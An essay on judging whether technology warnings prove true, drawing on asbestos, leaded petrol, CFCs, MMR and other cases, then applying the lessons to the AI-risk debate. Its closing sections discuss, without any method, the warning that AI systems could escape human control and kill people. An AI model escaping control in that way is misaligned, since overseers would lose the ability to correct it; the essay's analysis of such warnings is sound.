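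In 1990, for example, benzene turned up in bottles of Perrier water. Hansen and Tickner call the risk real because benzene causes cancer and people drank it. But the FDA estimated that drinking about half a litre of the water a day for many years might raise a person's risk of cancer by one in a million. That is negligible, so this was a false alarm.

Silicone breast implants may be a fifth false positive. The FDA restricted them from 1992 to 2006, largely because of fears that they caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Hansen and Tickner left the case open, while Mazur treated it as settled in the manufacturers' favour. Regulators have since linked some implants to a rare lymphoma, which was not the harm that prompted the restrictions.

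Even a perfect classification of the 88 cases would not show how often regulators are wrong. Greiner (2023), in *Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen*, a talk for Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, compares regulators' decisions to the results of medical tests. To know what share of a test's positive results are wrong, a doctor needs the total number of positive results. Hansen and Tickner started with complaints about regulation, so their cases don't provide the total number of decisions to regulate. Four mistakes would be 10% of 40 such decisions but only 0.1% of 4,000.

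A low error rate under existing rules also wouldn't predict the error rate under rules that required less evidence. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators make few false positives partly because they already demand strong evidence before they act. If so, governments that acted on weaker evidence would make more of these mistakes. The additional precautions might still be worth it, but the 88 cases can't show that they would be.

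Their list is better evidence about the critics. The critics had put these cases forward as overreactions, but about a third were real risks by Hansen and Tickner's standard. Cox's objections would remove some of them, but not PCBs, air pollution or the damage to the ozone layer.

### The critics' case

In *The Global Warming Alarm*, the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 71 past alarms that people had proposed as similar to the one over climate change. They kept 26, all of them predictions of human catastrophe that experts, politicians and the media had endorsed and that came with calls for strong action. They found that none of the 26 predictions was accurate.

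Green and Armstrong's count of zero true alarms is suspicious, because the warning about CFCs seems to meet every condition on their list and was broadly right. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011) explains that they also called an alarm false if the remedy did more harm than the problem. This confuses whether a warning was true with whether the response was wise. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but found its execution "disturbingly flawed".

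The two counts differ on mercury in fish, which Hansen and Tickner call a real risk. PJ Media replies that most Japanese women of childbearing age exceed the American safety limit, with no sign of harm to their children. This is weak evidence that the mercury is harmless, because fish also contains nutrients that help the brain develop, and these could hide a small effect of the mercury. The Japanese example is a better argument against telling pregnant women to give up fish altogether.

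Kabat, an epidemiologist, makes a more careful case in *Hyping Health Risks*. He accepts that tobacco and asbestos kill, but thinks researchers and officials exaggerate many weaker hazards. His examples are DDT as a cause of breast cancer, the electromagnetic fields around power lines, radon gas in homes and second-hand smoke. He argues that scientists may emphasise a positive result and neglect the negative ones, while agencies want to look responsive. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of his later book, adds that journalists often confuse a hazard, something that could cause harm, with the probability that it will.

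Kabat's account fits power lines well but second-hand smoke badly. An early study linked power lines to childhood leukaemia without measuring the fields in the homes, and decades of further research found at most a weak association. For second-hand smoke, the US Surgeon General concluded in 2006 that living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 20–30%. That is a small addition to a small risk, but it causes many deaths when tens of millions of people breathe the smoke.

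The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that needless precautions shorten lives by making people poorer. His record on individual warnings is poor. Hansen and Tickner's list includes seven cases from his 1995 book, and they class five as real risks, including global warming. His general argument is stronger, because it applies even when a warning is true. According to a calculation quoted by Econlib, a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. This comparison assumes that higher income causes better health, but healthier people may simply earn more. It also describes factories that decades of regulation had already made safer. In the asbestos mills of the 1920s, removing the dust would have done far more good than a pay rise.

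## Which signs separated true warnings from false ones

Past alarms don't provide a reliable estimate of how often warnings prove right, so anyone judging a new warning has to rely mostly on the features of that dispute. Several authors have suggested features to look for, but most of them started with disasters that someone had predicted, which makes it hard to tell whether false alarms had the same features.

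### The European Environment Agency's lessons

The European Environment Agency ended its 2001 collection with twelve lessons for governments. Most are procedural, such as monitoring health and the environment for decades, testing products under realistic conditions and keeping regulators independent of industry. The first lesson, on preparing for harms nobody has thought of, is the most useful for judging a warning. The editors point out that CFCs, PCBs and MTBE were new substances that lasted for years and would spread almost everywhere. Officials could have inferred from this alone that any problem would be slow to go away.

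The agency also found that obvious short-term injuries came before slower diseases in six of its case histories, including those of asbestos, benzene and radiation. An early injury is therefore a reason to look for further harm, but the absence of one is less informative, since no such injuries came before the harm from CFCs or BSE.

Novelty is a poor sign that a warning is true, because harmless technologies are also new when they appear. Recombinant bacteria were new in 1974, and they could also multiply and spread.

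### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

In their book *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy studied experts whose warnings were ignored. They call these experts Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their checklist, the "Cassandra coefficient", has 24 factors. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, notes that Clarke and Eddy want analysts to use judgement when applying it, not treat it as a formula.

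Clarke explained the checklist's four headings in an interview with Big Think. He considers the person giving the warning the most important. A good Cassandra is a recognised expert who relies on data, has not predicted disasters before and feels personally responsible for speaking up. Decision-makers are likely to ignore the warning if nobody is clearly in charge, if they have other plans or if they can't follow the mathematics. The issue itself may be complicated or unprecedented, or may sound faintly ridiculous, like an asteroid strike. Finally, Clarke asks whether critics dispute the data or dismiss the warning without doing so, and who pays them.

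Much of this explains why people ignore warnings but doesn't help tell true warnings from false ones. A busy official with no scientific training will probably ignore a false warning too.

The heading about the expert is more relevant, but it would have misled people in several disputes. Paul Berg met its conditions when he warned about recombinant DNA. But Lucy Deane, who reported the danger of asbestos dust, was a factory inspector with no international reputation, and French beekeepers were the first to suspect imidacloprid. Sutcliffe (2014) observes in *Don't let early warnings on innovation arrive too late* that early warnings often come from unexpected people, whose opinions companies and governments don't value.

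Clarke's question about the critics also has a gap, because people can draw a wrong conclusion from correct data. He defends the climate scientist James Hansen, who expects the sea to rise much faster than official forecasts predict, by saying that Hansen's critics never call his data wrong. But the tumours in rats that led to the cranberry scare were real, and it was still a mistake to assume that people eating cranberries faced a similar risk. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke said that the sea could rise 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. To rise even 6 metres by 2050, it would have to rise more than fifty times as fast as it does now.

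A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor grants that Clarke and Eddy are better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but doubts that they have explained how they do it. The reviewer, who picks shares for a living, was unimpressed by their example of an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. Thousands of similarly skilled people warn about particular companies, and most of their warnings look alike until the outcome is known. A reader of Clarke's essay in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* made the same point, that anyone who predicted a slump in every major city would be right about a few of them.

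The reviewer also tried the checklist on Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of the book's main cases. The person giving the warning scored high and the decision-makers moderate, but the issue and the critics scored low, so the warning would have received a fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy might well score it differently, which would confirm that two careful people can get opposite answers from the same list.

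Clarke's most useful suggestion is that people with a sound warning give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. An outsider can check whether they have done this without judging anyone's character.

### Resistance as pain

Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to New Technology*, focuses more on the effects of resistance than on its causes. He compares it to acute pain, which draws attention to an injury and makes a person change what they are doing. People who can't feel pain tend to die young because they overlook small injuries that then get worse. Similarly, protest can make managers examine neglected parts of a project, and delay or redesign the project. Bauer suggests that suppressing protest against nuclear power may have contributed to the Chernobyl disaster by allowing lower safety standards.

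The British campaign against compulsory vaccination fits this account well, because it probably helped to bring about the change to calf lymph.

Public resistance to a technology is a good reason to investigate it, but a poor guide to what the investigation will find. Bauer, who compares resistance to pain, accepts that it may exaggerate a problem or point to a "phantom" one, such as the fear that GM food caused illness. Serious harms can also meet little resistance, just as some serious diseases are painless. Hardly anyone objected to CFCs before 1974, or to thalidomide during most of the time it was on sale.

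### Seven signs in ten disputes

The histories of these disputes suggest seven signs. Each counts only if people could have seen it before they knew the outcome.

1. **A known hazard of the same kind.** A related substance or process has already caused similar harm, or this one has done so at higher doses.
2. **Injury among the most exposed.** The people or animals with the heaviest exposure are suffering harm that is hard to put down to chance.
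3. **A specific mechanism.** Competent people can explain step by step how the technology would do the harm.
4. **Exposure that is widespread and hard to reverse.**
5. **Missing safety evidence.** The seller controls the research, or nobody has done it.
6. **Costly action.** Insurers or others with money at risk behave as if the danger were real.
7. **Survival under testing.** Other people have tried to refute the objection and failed.

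The table grades ten well-known disputes as they stood in the year shown. The harm proved real in the first five and absent or negligible in the last five. A possible effect of fluoride on IQ is still disputed, but opponents had no evidence for it in 1950. "Partly" means the evidence was weak or incomplete. Frances Kelsey's doubts about thalidomide were not strictly a warning, because she raised them in private, but they are included so that her evidence can be compared with the rest.

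| Dispute | Known hazard | Injury | Mechanism | Exposure | Missing safety evidence | Costly action | Survived testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos and lung disease, 1918 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Leaded petrol and slow poisoning, 1925 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Untested |
| Thalidomide and the fetus, mid-1961 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Untested |
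| DDT and birds, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| CFCs and ozone, 1976 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Fluoridated water and serious illness, 1950 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Untested |
| Weedkiller on cranberries and cancer, 1959 | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cloned tumour viruses and cancer, 1974 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Untested |
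| MMR vaccine and autism, 1998 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Untested |
| GM food and illness, 1999 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |

Anyone who grades these famous cases today knows how they ended. The table therefore can't supply likelihood ratios, and another grader would change some of the entries. It is more useful for identifying signs that don't separate true warnings from false ones.

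Missing safety evidence is the sign that most clearly fails to separate true warnings from false ones, since it appears in full in three of each. Such evidence is often missing. The European Environment Agency reports that only about 3% of a €28.5 billion EU research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went on investigating hazards. In the United States, 26 academics complained that seed companies were restricting research on GM seeds. Gaps like these are a reason to discount a company's assurances, but they don't make harm more likely.

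The agency sometimes overlooks this distinction. Its 2013 chapter on GM crops, as quoted by The Nature Institute, says the critical lesson may be "the persistence of the same institutional patterns" seen with asbestos and BSE, rather than the evidence of harm. That persistence was a good argument for better tests but a poor reason to expect GM food to make people ill, which it didn't.

Injury among the people most exposed to a technology best separated true warnings from false ones. It was clear in four of the five true warnings and in none of the false ones. Once a technology has injured somebody, the remaining question is how much harm it does at ordinary exposures. But injuries count as a sign only if they are more common than chance would produce, which Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine could not show.

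Early injuries are also of little use in predicting the eventual scale of the harm. The deaths of the men who made tetraethyl lead could not indicate how exhaust fumes would affect children, and the known dangers of radiation were a poor basis for estimating the toll of reactor accidents.

The warning about CFCs was the only true one made before any worker or customer had come to harm. There was no reason to expect injured workers, because the gas was harmless to breathe and the damage would occur many kilometres overhead. A missing sign counts against a warning only if the sign would probably have appeared had the warning been true. For instance, if a pesticide were poisoning people who ate traces of it, we would expect some of the farm workers who sprayed it to be ill.

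The credentials of the people who propose a mechanism matter less than how many of its steps someone has checked. There were no injuries to cite as evidence against CFCs, so the case depended on the proposed mechanism, most of which researchers had confirmed by 1976. Equally distinguished scientists warned about recombinant DNA, but they lacked similar measurements to support their warning.

People rarely make sacrifices over a suspected danger, and others can misread those sacrifices. The life insurers who turned away asbestos workers were giving up premiums because they expected early deaths. The shops that cleared their shelves of cranberries in 1959 were reacting to the warning itself, so their action added no evidence. British supermarkets that dropped GM ingredients were responding to their customers. Insurers may also worry more about the size of a possible claim than its likelihood.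 Private insurers in the United States would cover each nuclear plant only up to $60 million, and in 1957 Congress agreed to pay for damage beyond that. The biologists who gave up their experiments in 1974 were plainly sincere, but they knew no more than their colleagues about whether the bacteria were dangerous.

The most convincing sign that a warning is true is that it has survived a serious test, but the test often comes too late. Half of the disputes in the table had not yet had such a test.

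Adding up the entries would be misleading because the evidence behind some was much more worrying than the evidence behind others. Thalidomide and fluoridated water each have two clear signs, but ordinary doses of thalidomide had damaged adults' nerves, while the only visible injury from fluoride at the planned dose was marks on teeth.

### Whether the harm is real and whether to act

The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume lists twelve "criteria for precautionary action". The list is sensible for a government deciding what to do, but confusing for anyone trying to work out whether a warning is true, because it combines different kinds of fact.

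Toxicity data and similarities to known hazards are evidence that the harm is real. Its severity, irreversibility and unfair distribution affect how bad it would be. Other signs concern how hard it would be to delay or forgo the technology, such as whether a substitute exists and how soon further research could settle the question. Persistence belongs in more than one group because it makes damage harder to undo and also helped DDT build up in birds and CFCs reach the stratosphere.

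A good substitute can make a precaution worth taking without making the harm any more likely. Suppose a harm would cost society £100 million and a precaution that fully prevents it would cost £5 million. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of harm is above 5%. If a good substitute cuts the cost of the precaution to £1 million, that threshold falls to 1%. Similarly, roll-on deodorants made it cheap to give up CFC sprays, but they were not evidence about whether the sprays damaged the ozone layer.

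Laws set different standards of proof depending on how serious a mistake would be. A 1973 Swedish law let regulators restrict a chemical on a "scientific suspicion of risk", which the European Environment Agency puts at a probability of 10–33%. Criminal courts require far more certainty because convicting an innocent person is a grave mistake.

In its conclusions to the 2013 volume, the European Environment Agency argues that the risk of irreversible harm favours caution, because society loses only some time if governments cancel an unnecessary precaution, but governments can't restore an extinct species. This is right about extinct species and long-lasting pollution, but it overlooks that delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a useful heart drug.

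### Marks of inertia

One frequent sign that opposition comes from inertia is that the objectors mention no harm except lost income. The Luddites complained largely about this, and they were right about their own trades. The sign therefore doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but a forecast of lost income alone gives everyone else little reason to fear the technology.

People who oppose a technology because it threatens their income may claim that it does other harm, to win support. In the United States, where dairy farmers were losing sales to margarine, its opponents claimed that it caused sterility, baldness and stunted growth. Much later, researchers found that the trans fats in many margarines cause heart disease. This did not vindicate the earlier opponents, who had named the wrong harms and had no evidence for them.

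Another sign of a false warning is that its supporters change their reasons whenever someone answers them but keep the same conclusion. After large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, some campaigners blamed the mercury preservative in other vaccines. Manufacturers removed it from nearly all routine American childhood vaccines, but autism diagnoses kept rising, and the campaigners began to blame the number of vaccines instead. Changing an argument can also be honest, as when Yandell Henderson dropped his mistaken claim about undiluted tetraethyl lead and made a forecast specific enough for others to check.

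The most telling sign of a false warning is that no result would satisfy the objector, so it helps to ask opponents of a technology what evidence would change their minds. Berg and his colleagues had a good answer in 1974. They asked for experiments on the risk, and many of them supported looser rules when the results were reassuring. Defenders of a technology should face the same question. Merrell insisted that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy but was unwilling to run the study that might have shown otherwise.

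### The reversal test

Some people prefer things as they are. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord call this status quo bias when the preference is irrational, and they propose a way to detect it in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each chose from six combinations of price and reliability. Among those with the reliable supply, 60% preferred what they already had and 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58% preferred their own unreliable service. It is unlikely that both groups just happened to have the service that suited them best.

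The test applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks an increase would be bad has to say whether a decrease would be bad too. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present level is about right, since most possible levels are not the best one.

Bostrom and Ord use human intelligence as their example. Many people believe that a medically safe way of making everyone cleverer would do more harm than good, but very few would want to make everyone less clever. People who hold both views therefore need some reason to think that the current level of intelligence is ideal. They can legitimately pass the test by showing that the burdens of making the change, or a small chance of disaster, might outweigh the likely gain.

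"The Reversal Test" extends its example to address the worry about the disruption that change brings. A chemical gets into the water and slightly damages everybody's brain, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the chemical disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would put the chemical back to prevent this. Someone who would accept the increase in these circumstances can't object to greater intelligence as such.

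Steve Clarke argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than its inventors thought. It certainly doesn't suit most disputes about poisons. The amount of lead in petrol can't go below zero, and zero is obviously the best level for a poison with no benefits, so preferring it isn't suspicious. The test is more useful for fluoride, because a campaigner who opposes adding it to water but accepts wells with naturally higher levels needs to explain the difference.

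Status quo bias can also protect a technology once it is widely used. When nearly every car ran on leaded petrol, the people who wanted to remove it were the ones proposing a change. The European Environment Agency argues that the dominance of lead, asbestos and CFCs in their markets held back the development of substitutes.

### Why an interested objector can be right

People who stand to lose from a technology would probably object to it whether or not it was dangerous, so their objections are weak evidence of danger. Their observations and measurements are stronger evidence because other people can check them.

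A financial interest may even put someone in a better position to notice harm. French beekeepers had money at stake when they accused a seed treatment of disorienting their bees in the 1990s, but they also opened the hives every week and knew how many bees normally came back.

Harry Markopolos, the analyst who tried to expose Madoff, began studying Madoff's returns because his employer wanted a competing product. According to Big Think, he went to the US financial regulator six times with formulas and charts. Even if the officials discounted everything he said about Madoff's character, they could have asked someone to check his arithmetic.

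## What each side of the AI debate takes from this history

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) and people who dismiss the warnings both cite past disputes over technology. The warnings range from lost jobs to the claim that AI systems cleverer than people will escape human control and kill everyone. Sceptics answer that every new technology causes alarm, which usually fades. Those who take the warnings seriously reply that companies have often ignored sound warnings while their profits grew. AI resembles several earlier technologies with very different records, so the history may settle less than either side thinks.

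### AI as the latest panic

The sceptics use terms that predate the current debate. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially one that young people use. Thierer argued that technopanics rely on "threat inflation", or presenting a danger as greater than a disinterested analysis would support. Bad news helps newspapers sell copies, campaign groups raise money and companies sell protection. When parents worried about predators on social networks, for example, some firms that sold age-checking software lobbied to make it compulsory.

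Most of Thierer's examples are media, such as comic books and video games. He also included warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor", and events have partly supported him. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did about $10 billion of damage, which was serious but not a national catastrophe. However, his explanation is incomplete because newspapers and campaigners also gain from publicising true warnings. Their incentives are a reason to discount the volume of alarm, but not the evidence behind it.

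Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, applied the idea to AI and called 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for such panics. The investor Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version in June 2023, when he argued in a piece for his venture capital firm, a16z, that every important new technology has set off a moral panic. He cited Pessimists Archive, which quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng wondering whether the archive will one day feature today's statements about extinction.

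Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules. The names come from American Prohibition. His firm invests in AI companies, so readers can question his motives in the same way. He also conceded that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about, so his case depends on a separate claim, that AI is only mathematics and code and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. That claim doesn't address the danger, because a machine doesn't have to be alive to do something its makers didn't intend. He made a stronger point when he asked what evidence would show the warning to be false.

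More recent versions of this argument vary in quality. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, Miron says he would bet that this time is no different, because catastrophic predictions overestimate harm. But three of his examples are people who expected too little of a technology, including the Microsoft chief executive who thought the iPhone would fail. These examples suggest that experts underestimate new technology, so they give little reason to ignore a warning about how powerful AI will become.

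Mani Basharzad, a researcher at a British free-market institute, wrote FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (August 2026) in response to an open letter in which prominent economists called for urgent preparation. He argues that governments should wait for clear evidence of widespread economic harm. Robert Kehoe proposed much the same rule for leaded petrol. That rule is less dangerous for unemployment, which governments measure every month, than for a poison that builds up unnoticed. Basharzad also cites David Ricardo's worries about machinery as a case of technological pessimism, but this example counts against his argument because hand-loom weavers were losing their livelihoods when Ricardo wrote.

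The strongest version is Ben Landau-Taylor's, because he compares AI only with other predicted catastrophes. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), he describes popular fears since 1918 that technology would destroy civilisation through bombing, nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. In his account, serious thinkers first show that a disaster is possible in principle. Some of them then argue, on weaker grounds, that it is only a decade or two away, and journalists and activists drop the remaining caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

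Landau-Taylor wants people to judge the AI warning on its technical merits and to look hardest at the step from "possible" to "soon", which is good advice for any warning. He doesn't conclude that the AI warning must be false. His list is less persuasive as a record of false alarms, partly because nuclear war remains possible. He also notes that industry cleaned up rivers and replaced CFCs, but it did so largely because governments acted on warnings and required it.

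### Losing an argument and being wrong

Transformer makes the related prediction that opponents of AI will lose. Its first example is Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe who complained to the city's ruler about the printing press in the early 1470s. He wrote that printers were ruining scribes like him and selling erotic books so cheaply that even young girls were reading Ovid. The ruler ignored him. Transformer expects the economic backlash against AI to fail for the same reason the Luddites' campaign did. Cheaper legal advice, for example, would annoy junior lawyers but please everyone who needs a lawyer.

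Transformer acknowledges that AI may be different because it threatens lawyers, doctors and writers, who have far more political influence than weavers had. Either way, the forecast is about the opponents' power and numbers, not whether they are right. The British inspectors who warned about asbestos in 1898 were right but had little effect for three decades. Opponents of compulsory vaccination won their exemption, also in 1898, although they were wrong to claim that the vaccine didn't work.

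### AI as the latest ignored warning

In 2017, Clarke and Eddy, who wrote the checklist for spotting neglected experts, profiled Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that an AI much cleverer than people would probably wipe them out unless its makers had first given it suitable values. Clarke and Eddy asked whether he was a modern Cassandra, and recalled the engineers who warned about the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* before it exploded in 1986.

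The *Challenger* comparison is too generous to Yudkowsky. The engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier launches, while he was making predictions about a machine that nobody had built. He told Clarke and Eddy that nobody knew whether it was five, forty or sixty years away, and that waiting for certainty would mean acting too late. That can be a good reason to prepare for a danger, but the same argument applies equally to imaginary dangers.

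Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares set out the full argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the magazine India's World discussed it in articles with the same title. Aaronson notes that the book draws lessons from the Wright brothers, the Second World War and Chernobyl. The India's World article describes how Thomas Midgley took a holiday to recover from lead poisoning and then went back to promoting leaded petrol as safe. The story shows that a clever person can deceive himself about a danger he has experienced, but it can't show that AI developers are doing so.

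Around 2008, Aaronson dismissed Yudkowsky's warnings as comically premature. He has since moved closer to Yudkowsky's view because AI advanced so quickly and began to show some of the behaviour Yudkowsky had predicted. He remains much less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares, but wants governments to be more cautious. His reason for changing his mind is better than any comparison with lead because it concerns AI itself.

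Other researchers use the history more narrowly, to explain how companies delay regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for better evidence helped to protect the industries, but it doesn't conclude that governments should act without evidence. Its first aim is to make AI risks easier to find and study, and it lists 15 regulatory goals for doing so. Like Paul Berg's request for experiments on recombinant bacteria, this is sensible even if most of the warnings turn out to be false.

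*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also uses tobacco as an example. It argues that the industry's suppression of independent research left consumers less able to choose and led to expensive litigation. The report pairs this example with successes such as seat belts and building codes, where rules supported both innovation and public trust.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) summarises earlier work that accuses AI companies of using methods similar to those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The AI companies control the data and computing power that researchers need, fund academic research and sponsor academic events. That alone doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since seed companies also restricted research and GM food proved safe to eat.

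AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in an important way. Cigarette companies publicly denied the danger of their products for decades, while in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Andreessen suspects that such people are boasting about the importance of their work. Even if he is right about some of them, they are still publicly warning of the danger.

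### Which technologies to compare AI with

Scott Alexander argues on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that one false alarm, such as an old fear of coffee, proves nothing about AI, because people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. Sceptics could use past panics to discount fears of AI only if false panics were more common than neglected dangers, and he thinks nobody has shown that they are. He finds the same fault on his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander argues that Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that superintelligent AI is possible.

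A count of past alarms would help only if people agreed on which ones to count. Suppose that 10% of serious warnings about communications media had proved true, 30% of those about nuclear technology and 60% of those about industrial chemicals. These figures are invented, but the ranking is plausible. Critics of print, radio and comic books mostly predicted a moral collapse that never came, while asbestos, lead and CFCs did great harm. Opponents of nuclear power were right about the frequency of accidents but exaggerated the deaths. If the warning about AI also had a sign with a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning one three times as common among true warnings as among false ones, the probability that it was true would be 25%, about 56% or about 82%, depending on which group it was compared with.

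| AI grouped with | Assumed share of warnings that proved true | Probability after finding the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Communications media | 10% | 25% |
| Nuclear technology | 30% | 56% |
| Industrial chemicals | 60% | 82% |

Moving AI from the media group to the chemicals group multiplies the starting odds by 13.5, while Mazur's results suggest that a warning from a scientific source multiplies the odds by only about 3. Someone who chooses a group has therefore largely determined their conclusion before looking at any evidence about AI.

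There is a case for each grouping. Chatbots produce text and pictures, and teachers complain about them much as earlier generations complained about radio. Like makers of leaded petrol, AI companies sell a product whose side effects may affect people who never bought it. Like nuclear technology, AI has military uses, so governments fear falling behind. Many Americans compare AI with more recent technology. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says they doubt they will benefit from AI because of their experience of technology over the past 20 years.

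Some people on both sides of the AI debate compare AI to nuclear power, but they draw opposite lessons. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* argues that excessive regulation made America give up its lead in nuclear energy to China, and that restricting data centres would repeat the mistake. India's World says Yudkowsky and Soares want people to treat superintelligence as an engineer would treat a reactor behaving strangely, by shutting it down.

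Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) compares AI to three chemicals and draws a different policy from each. Mustard gas suggests an international ban. Dynamite, which helped Prussia defeat France in 1870, suggests making AI tools widely available so that defenders have them too. Leaded petrol suggests listening to critics before a product spreads. A government can't both ban a system and distribute it widely, so it has to decide which comparison fits before it can base a policy on this history.

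Comparing warnings is more useful than comparing technologies. The fear that chatbots will stop pupils from thinking is comparable to earlier fears about media, and the fear that companies will conceal bad test results is comparable to the tobacco and asbestos cases. The warning that AI will escape human control has no good comparison group, because earlier technologies such as lead and television were not expected to pursue goals of their own. Recombinant bacteria are a partial match because they could multiply without human help. The fear that they would spread disease was a false alarm, but one case is a poor basis for estimating how likely the warning about AI is to prove right.

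### Why no extinction warning has come true

Sceptics sometimes point out that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. This argument is an example of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived, because nobody would be alive to make it if one of those predictions had been right.

If scientists on 100 planets warned that a new machine would kill everyone on their planet, and they were right on 50, historians on the other 50 would record a false alarm. If the scientists were right on only one, historians on the other 99 would record the same thing. Survivors therefore couldn't tell from their own records whether the danger had been 50% or 1%, so the lack of a past warning of complete extinction that proved right is almost worthless as evidence.

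*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that the same bias leads people to underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes such as asteroid strikes, because humans could only have evolved on a planet where past disasters hadn't prevented it. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this bias by using the date the Earth formed. If events that destroy planets were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that such natural events strike a planet less than once in a billion years on average. But their method can't be used for a danger that people have only just created.

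Survivorship bias doesn't excuse most of the failed predictions on Landau-Taylor's list, because the predicted disasters would have left plenty of witnesses. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and people could see that it didn't happen on the scale he expected. Failures like this count against forecasters who predict the collapse of civilisation.

Survivorship bias undermines one argument against extinction warnings, but it isn't evidence that they are right. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% for other reasons should still put it at 1% after learning about the bias.

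Sceptics could make a better argument by counting predictions. If 200 people each predicted human extinction from a different cause, at most one could be right, so their average chance of being right could not exceed 0.5%, whatever survivors' records showed. This is a good reason to doubt a prediction chosen at random, but a much weaker reason to doubt a particular warning, because one prediction with strong evidence could be far more likely than the other 199.

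People can still test an extinction warning by examining how the disaster would happen. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, some people feared it might create a particle that would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and astronomers would have noticed if these were destroying stars. Survivorship bias doesn't undermine that answer, because people on Earth would still be alive to see distant stars destroyed.

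### Past restraint as a precedent

In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that mankind had never gone back on a new invention. He was talking about aircraft, but people now say much the same about AI. The later bans on CFCs and leaded petrol are exceptions to his claim, though both products had substitutes by then.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many more cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. Maas thinks people underestimate how often countries abandon weapons, because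 they forget the ones that were never built.

Maas's list is less encouraging than its length suggests. He says that only a few of his cases clearly reflect concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. The list includes electric cars, which lost buyers to petrol cars in the early twentieth century, and French hovertrains, which were abandoned because of political conflicts of interest. Neither case shows a society refusing something valuable because it was dangerous. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test and collects only cases in which somebody gave up a substantial benefit because of harms that would mainly have fallen on others.

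The favourite precedent in the AI debate is the pause in recombinant DNA research. In January 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, where the biologists had gathered in 1975, to draw up principles for their own field. In March 2023 signatories to an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but no leading company did.

The biologists had an easier task. A few laboratories did the work, and much of the money came from public agencies that could attach conditions to their grants. The scientists risked losing their lead over rivals, but not billions of dollars of investment. They could also run experiments to learn when to relax the rules. Even so, some Europeans suspected the Americans of trying to protect their head start. That suspicion would be far stronger between the United States and China.

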